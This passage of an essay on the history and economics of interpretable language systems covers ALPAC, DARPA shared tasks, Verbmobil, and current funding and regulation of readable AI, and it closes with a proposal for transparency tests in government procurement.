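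In the 1950s the US government began funding machine translation, largely to read Soviet science. By 1964 the agencies funding it wanted advice, and the National Academy of Sciences appointed a committee, ALPAC, under John Pierce of Bell Labs. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) put the total spending at $19.8 million over about ten years, or roughly $200 million in today's money. The Department of Defense paid $11.9 million of it.

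The committee compared the prices of machine and human translation. The Air Force's machine translation system for Russian, with people correcting the output, cost $36 per 1,000 Russian words. Its staff translators cost $40 and its contractors $33. Another government service, which employed scientists and other specialists part-time at home, charged $16 per 1,000 English words. English usually needs more words than Russian, so the real gap was somewhat smaller. Editors also preferred this service's translations.

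Better software could not easily have closed the gap. Correcting the machine's output made up 31% of the cost of machine translation, so translation would still have cost about $25 per 1,000 words even if the output had needed no correction. There was also no shortage of translators. About 500 were looking for work through the employment service in Washington, which had no requests for a full-time translator.

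ALPAC saw "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation", but Pierce recommended spending $2.5 million to $3 million a year on computational linguistics, which was more than the government's average annual spending on machine translation had been. He wanted reviewers to judge the work as science. The warning about machine translation had much more effect than the funding recommendation, and *A Pendulum Swung Too Far* (Church, 2011) describes the report as largely responsible for a funding winter in the field.

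The first structured language programs to lose their funding lost it to human translators, not to statistical methods, because the buyers wanted readable English and translators could provide it more cheaply.

The report also warns about demonstrations. In 1954, Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a program that produced sentences such as "Gasoline is prepared by chemical methods from crude oil." These read better than anything systems produced from ordinary scientific articles ten years later, because the demonstrators had chosen simple text. Pierce wrote that work with "miniature models of language" had "proved seriously deceptive". Interpretability researchers who report readable circuits for hand-picked tasks in small models have the same reason to be careful.

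### How a score favoured statistics

DARPA, the US military's research agency, stopped funding speech research in the mid-1970s. When it resumed about ten years later, it gave several teams the same task and data, then scored their systems on a common test. It originally did this partly to guard against fraud. In *Language resources, intelligence, and community*, Liberman (2018) considers these shared tasks a critical part of AI's move from hand-written logical rules to machine learning. AI Magazine (2020), summarising a history by Liberman and Charles Wayne, a former DARPA manager, attributes the agency's success in language technology to shared tasks, numerical targets and funding that lasted for years.

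A shared task doesn't have to favour statistical systems, but the usual way of scoring one does. Suppose a test has 1,000 sentences. A grammar analyses 600 of them and gets 570 right, while a statistical system answers all 1,000 and gets 650 right. (The numbers are invented.)

| Scoring rule | Grammar | Statistical system |
|---|---|---|
| One point for each right answer | 570 | 650 |
| One point for each right answer, minus one for each wrong answer | 540 | 300 |

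The first scoring rule suits a buyer who wants as many answers as possible, and the second suits one who prefers no answer to a wrong one. Neither rule awards points for showing how the system reached its answer, so a team that spent a year making its system easier to understand would not have scored any higher for it.

Scores also changed how people worked. A researcher could make a small change, run the previous year's test data, and keep the change if the score went up. Work on rare constructions seldom raised the score. Church says that attempts to handle unusual dependencies between distant words tended to fix a few odd cases and break a larger number of ordinary ones.

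Church, who helped bring statistics back, explains the revival in practical terms. AI funding had collapsed again between 1987 and 1993, and researchers were ready for something that produced dependable results. In 1993 Church and Robert Mercer wrote that working from large amounts of text suited the new emphasis on "numerical evaluations and concrete deliverables". They had wanted only "a seat at the table", but by 2011 Church thought statistical work had left hardly any room for other approaches.

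Church suggested that the field swings between rules and data about every 20 years, and that rules might return in the 2010s, with machine translation using "richer and richer linguistic representations". Within about five years, neural networks had taken over machine translation with less explicit linguistics than before. In *The Future of Computational Linguistics*, Church and Liberman (2021) again saw signs of a change. Structured systems may return, but two or three swings are weak evidence that they will.

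Gururaja and colleagues interviewed 26 language researchers for a 2023 study. The researchers described cycles in the field, but they also described unprecedented changes, including in the role of benchmarks and in shared software. Shared software makes it easy to build on whatever most people already use, so a new kind of network has to compete with existing models and the years of engineering behind them.

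### Verbmobil

Germany's Verbmobil project was probably the best chance that structured language systems ever had. From 1993 to 2000, universities and companies built a system to translate spoken conversations about appointments and travel between German, English and Japanese. Becker (2002), in *Large Spoken Language Dialogue Systems*, gives the budget:

- The German research ministry paid DM 62.7 million for the first phase and DM 53.3 million for the second.
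- The participating companies invested DM 32.6 million.
- Related industrial research came to about DM 20 million.

The total was DM 168.6 million, about €85 million, and more than 900 employees and students took part at one time or another.

Spontaneous speech is hard to parse with a grammar. In the project's recordings, 21% of speakers' turns contained at least one self-correction, such as "I need a car next Tuesday oops Monday". One component looked for these corrections and proposed a cleaned-up version of the turn before parsing.

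The designers didn't trust any single method of translation, so the final system ran five at once and chose among their results. One method, semantic transfer, was compositional in the sense used here. A grammar gave the German sentence a formal meaning representation, rules turned this into an English one, and another grammar produced the English sentence from it. The statistical method learned from translated conversations which words and phrases tended to correspond, and searched for the most probable English sentence.

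In June 2000, evaluators at the University of Hamburg judged whether each translation was approximately correct without knowing which method had produced it. Ney, Matusov and colleagues (2007), in *Statistical MT from TMI-1988 to TMI-2007*, report these results:

| Method | Translations judged wrong |
|---|---|
| Semantic transfer | 62% |
| Based on the speaker's intention (a request, a suggestion and so on) | 60% |
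| Based on stored examples | 51% |
| Statistical | 29% |

Ney, who led the winning group, reports with colleagues that about 100 scientists a year worked on Verbmobil, and that only five of them worked on statistical translation, from 1996 on. That is about 25 person-years out of some 800. The comparison slightly exaggerates the difference in effort, since many of the others were working on speech recognition or speech synthesis, which every method needed.

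The table leaves out the fifth method. Its developer reports in *Verbmobil*, Wahlster's collection of papers on the project, that 79% of its translations were approximately correct. That would put it ahead of the statistical method if the tests were comparable. But it also learned everything from translated text, using statistics to match up the words, so its result is not evidence in favor of hand-written grammars.

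The complete system did better than most of its parts. Wahlster claims that more than 80% of its translations were approximately correct and that 90% of the dialogues achieved their purpose. Since the system could choose between five translations, the grammar may have supplied some good ones that the other methods missed, but we can't tell how many from the overall figures.

A good deal of Verbmobil survived. A catalogue of language resources still listed its speech recordings in 2014. The English grammar that Stanford researchers began for the project outlived it by decades, and *Implementing a theory at scale* (Flickinger, 2024) describes how it was still expanding after 30 years. The grammar has had a few commercial uses but is mainly a research tool. The statistical group's method of translating phrase by phrase spread much further, to many other groups, and Franz Och, who had worked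 on it in Verbmobil, later led Google's translation team.

The ministry paid for and received an ambitious piece of linguistics, but only the small side project spread into products, because the evaluators judged only whether the translation was right. They gave the grammar no credit for letting a linguist find out why it had gone wrong.

### Two attempts to sell structure

Powerset, a San Francisco start-up, licensed a deep parser from PARC, the research centre founded by Xerox, and tried to use it for web search. Ordinary search engines at the time mostly matched words. Powerset analysed both the user's question and the sentences in its index, so it could in principle tell "Who did Google buy?" from "Who bought Google?"

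Powerset's public product, launched in May 2008, covered Wikipedia and not the whole web. Microsoft bought the company that summer for a price that news reports put at about $100 million, and used some of its technology in the search engine Bing. Microsoft therefore paid for compositional semantics, at least as part of a package with a team of engineers, but its aim was better search results. Deep parsing never became the main way of searching the web.

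Voice assistants kept hand-designed meanings for longer. In 2018 Amazon researchers described the Alexa Meaning Representation Language, which represented a request as a graph of actions, things and the roles they played. People had to define the types of action and thing in advance. This works well when the assistant can do only a limited number of tasks, such as playing a song or setting a timer, but every new ability needs new definitions.

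In February 2025 Amazon announced Alexa+, which uses large language models to interpret requests. Some structure remains, but it is now at the boundary between the model and the outside world, as in the text-to-SQL systems described earlier. To turn on a lamp, the model still has to call a particular program with particular settings. Few users had ever seen the old graphs, so they had no reason to object to the change.

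### What readable AI has to spend

Today's projects have government and philanthropic funders. The British government's research agency ARIA committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, the programme for mathematical guarantees about AI systems. ARIA has since shifted its emphasis from developing its own machine learning towards tools for writing and checking specifications. LawZero, a non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded in 2025, started with about $30 million from philanthropists. It aims to build an AI system that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own.

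Guide Labs, which makes Steerling-8B, raised $9 million in its first large round. Goodfire, which mostly analyses and adjusts ordinary models, raised $150 million in February 2026. This suggests that investors see a bigger market in tools for the models people already use, though two companies are a tiny sample.

Quantinuum raised about $600 million in 2025, but investors were buying a share in a maker of quantum computers. Its research on compositional language models is a small part of the business, and could continue for years without customers of its own, as long as the company wants to keep doing it.

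| Project | Money | Who paid |
|---|---|---|
| US machine translation, to 1965 | $19.8 million | Military, intelligence and science agencies |
| Verbmobil, 1993–2000 | About €85 million | German government (69%) and industry |
| Safeguarded AI | £59 million | British government |
| LawZero, at its launch | About $30 million | Philanthropists |
| Guide Labs, first large round | $9 million | Investors |
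| Goodfire, 2026 round | $150 million | Investors |
| Training GPT-4 | More than $100 million | OpenAI |

The last figure comes from a 2023 remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Frontier models have become much more expensive since, but the figure is still useful for scale. At the 100-fold to 1,000-fold penalty for weight sparsity, the sparse equivalent of a $100 million model would cost $10 billion to $100 billion to train. If LawZero spent its entire starting budget on one sparse model, the result would be equivalent to an ordinary model that cost $30,000 to $300,000.

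The main training run for Steerling, a model with a concept layer, took roughly 161,000 processor-hours, which costs a little over $300,000 at an assumed $2 an hour. A small company can afford several such runs, so lack of money isn't what stops people from testing these designs at moderate scale, though it would stop an independent group from testing them at the frontier.

The large laboratories could pay for structured and interpretable systems, and they already employ interpretability teams, though they don't publish what these teams cost. They pay for transparency when they can use the results themselves, to decide whether to release a model or to find the cause of a fault, as with the model that answered in Russian. But the models they want to understand are the opaque ones they are about to sell, so their teams have a strong reason to improve post hoc tools and a much weaker one to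 replace the architecture.

### What the law asks for

Regulators could create a demand for interpretable systems that customers have not. The European Union's AI Act comes closest to doing this. Article 13 requires systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or credit decisions, to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it properly. People affected by some of these decisions also have a right to an explanation of the system's role.

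Neither rule specifies a type of model. A company can try to comply by using an interpretable model, or an opaque one with documentation and a post hoc explanation. Providers of general-purpose models have to document them, and providers of the most capable ones also have to test them, reduce serious risks and report incidents. Building an interpretable model would not exempt a provider from these duties.

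The American state laws on frontier AI rely on disclosure as well. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report critical incidents and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act has similar requirements for safety plans and incident reports. "Transparency" in these laws mostly means telling the public what the company does, so a developer could comply fully without understanding any circuit in its model.

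DARPA, whose shared tasks had done much to advance statistical methods, later ran a programme called Explainable AI. The programme spent public money on research into transparency itself, but it didn't oblige the armed forces to buy the results.

### Where readable models kept their customers

In credit scoring, interpretable models never went away. A traditional scorecard gives an applicant points for each factor and adds them up. American lenders who refuse someone credit have to state the specific reasons, and a scorecard makes this easy. The official commentary on the rule accepts the following method, shown here with invented numbers for a lender whose pass mark is 390:

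| Factor | Applicant's points | Average for people who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying bills on time | 120 | 180 | 60 |
| Share of credit limit in use | 90 | 130 | 40 |
| Length of credit history | 80 | 85 | 5 |
| Total | 290 | 395 | 105 |

The lender tells the applicant that the main reasons were late payments and heavy use of existing credit. Because the score is just a sum, the lender can trace these reasons exactly to the points the applicant lost.

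The law is one reason scorecards survived. Another is that credit data comes in columns that already mean something, and Rudin found that simple models lose little or no accuracy on data like this. The law requires lenders to give reasons but doesn't require them to use a scorecard. Some now use more complex models and calculate the reasons afterwards, which raises doubts about whether those reasons reflect how the model made its decision.

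Medicine has a law that rewards readability more directly. Since 2016, some software that advises American doctors has been exempt from regulation as a medical device, provided the doctor can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The exemption saves developers time and money, which gives them a reason to make their software transparent. A simple points score for stroke risk can easily meet the condition because a doctor can redo the sum by hand.

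The exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images, so makers of such software have to go through the regulator. The US Food and Drug Administration has authorised more than a thousand AI devices, most of them in radiology, and many contain opaque neural networks. Readable models stayed in use where the data was a short list of facts about a patient, but developers working with images accepted the regulatory burden to get the better performance of a neural network. As data, language is much more like an image than like a short list of facts.

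### Which causes of decline would return

The grammars needed new expert labour for every subject and every language, and their funders grew unwilling to pay for it. Most readable networks train on ordinary text or on labels that a program produced, so they would avoid this expense, and it would not be the reason if they failed commercially.

The way buyers compare systems is likely to hurt interpretable AI as it hurt earlier structured systems. A customer choosing between two models sees their answers, speed and price. If the readable model is slightly worse on any of these, the customer has to value its readability enough to make up the difference, and most customers have no way to measure readability. Safety makes this worse in one respect, because a bad translation annoys the person who paid for it, whereas a disaster caused by an AI system would mostly harm people who had never bought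 anything from the developer.

A useful rule would therefore have to measure transparency and tie money to the result. For example, a government could refuse to buy a general-purpose model for running power grids, handling intelligence or similar work unless it passed an outside test. The test could combine two from earlier sections, checking whether evaluators can predict the model's behaviour from its developer's explanation and whether they can find planted faults. Neither high scores on ordinary benchmarks nor documentation alone would make a model eligible.

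The rule should not require a particular architecture, because an ordinary model that passed with the help of post hoc tools would serve the government just as well. Legislators who required sparse weights or concept layers would also repeat the grammar-writers' mistake of guessing the right structure in advance.

How much such a rule would change depends on how much business it covered. If an ordinary model costs C to train and a readable one needs k times as much compute, the developer has to recover an extra

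(k − 1) × C

If C is $100 million, a design with k = 2 would need an extra $100 million in profit from customers who insisted on readability. One large government could plausibly supply that. At k = 100, the design would need an extra $9.9 billion, before counting the higher cost of running the model. No purchasing rule for a few sensitive uses would bring in that much. Raising it would take a licensing law for every frontier model sold in a major market, which would stop the opaque competitor from selling there.

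A cheaper first step than either would be for a funding agency to run the same test as a shared task, with a common set of models, hidden faults and a published score, and pay several teams to compete for some years. DARPA did this for speech and translation long before there was a mass market for them. The teams would at last have a number to improve, and buyers and legislators could use the first results to set a realistic pass mark.
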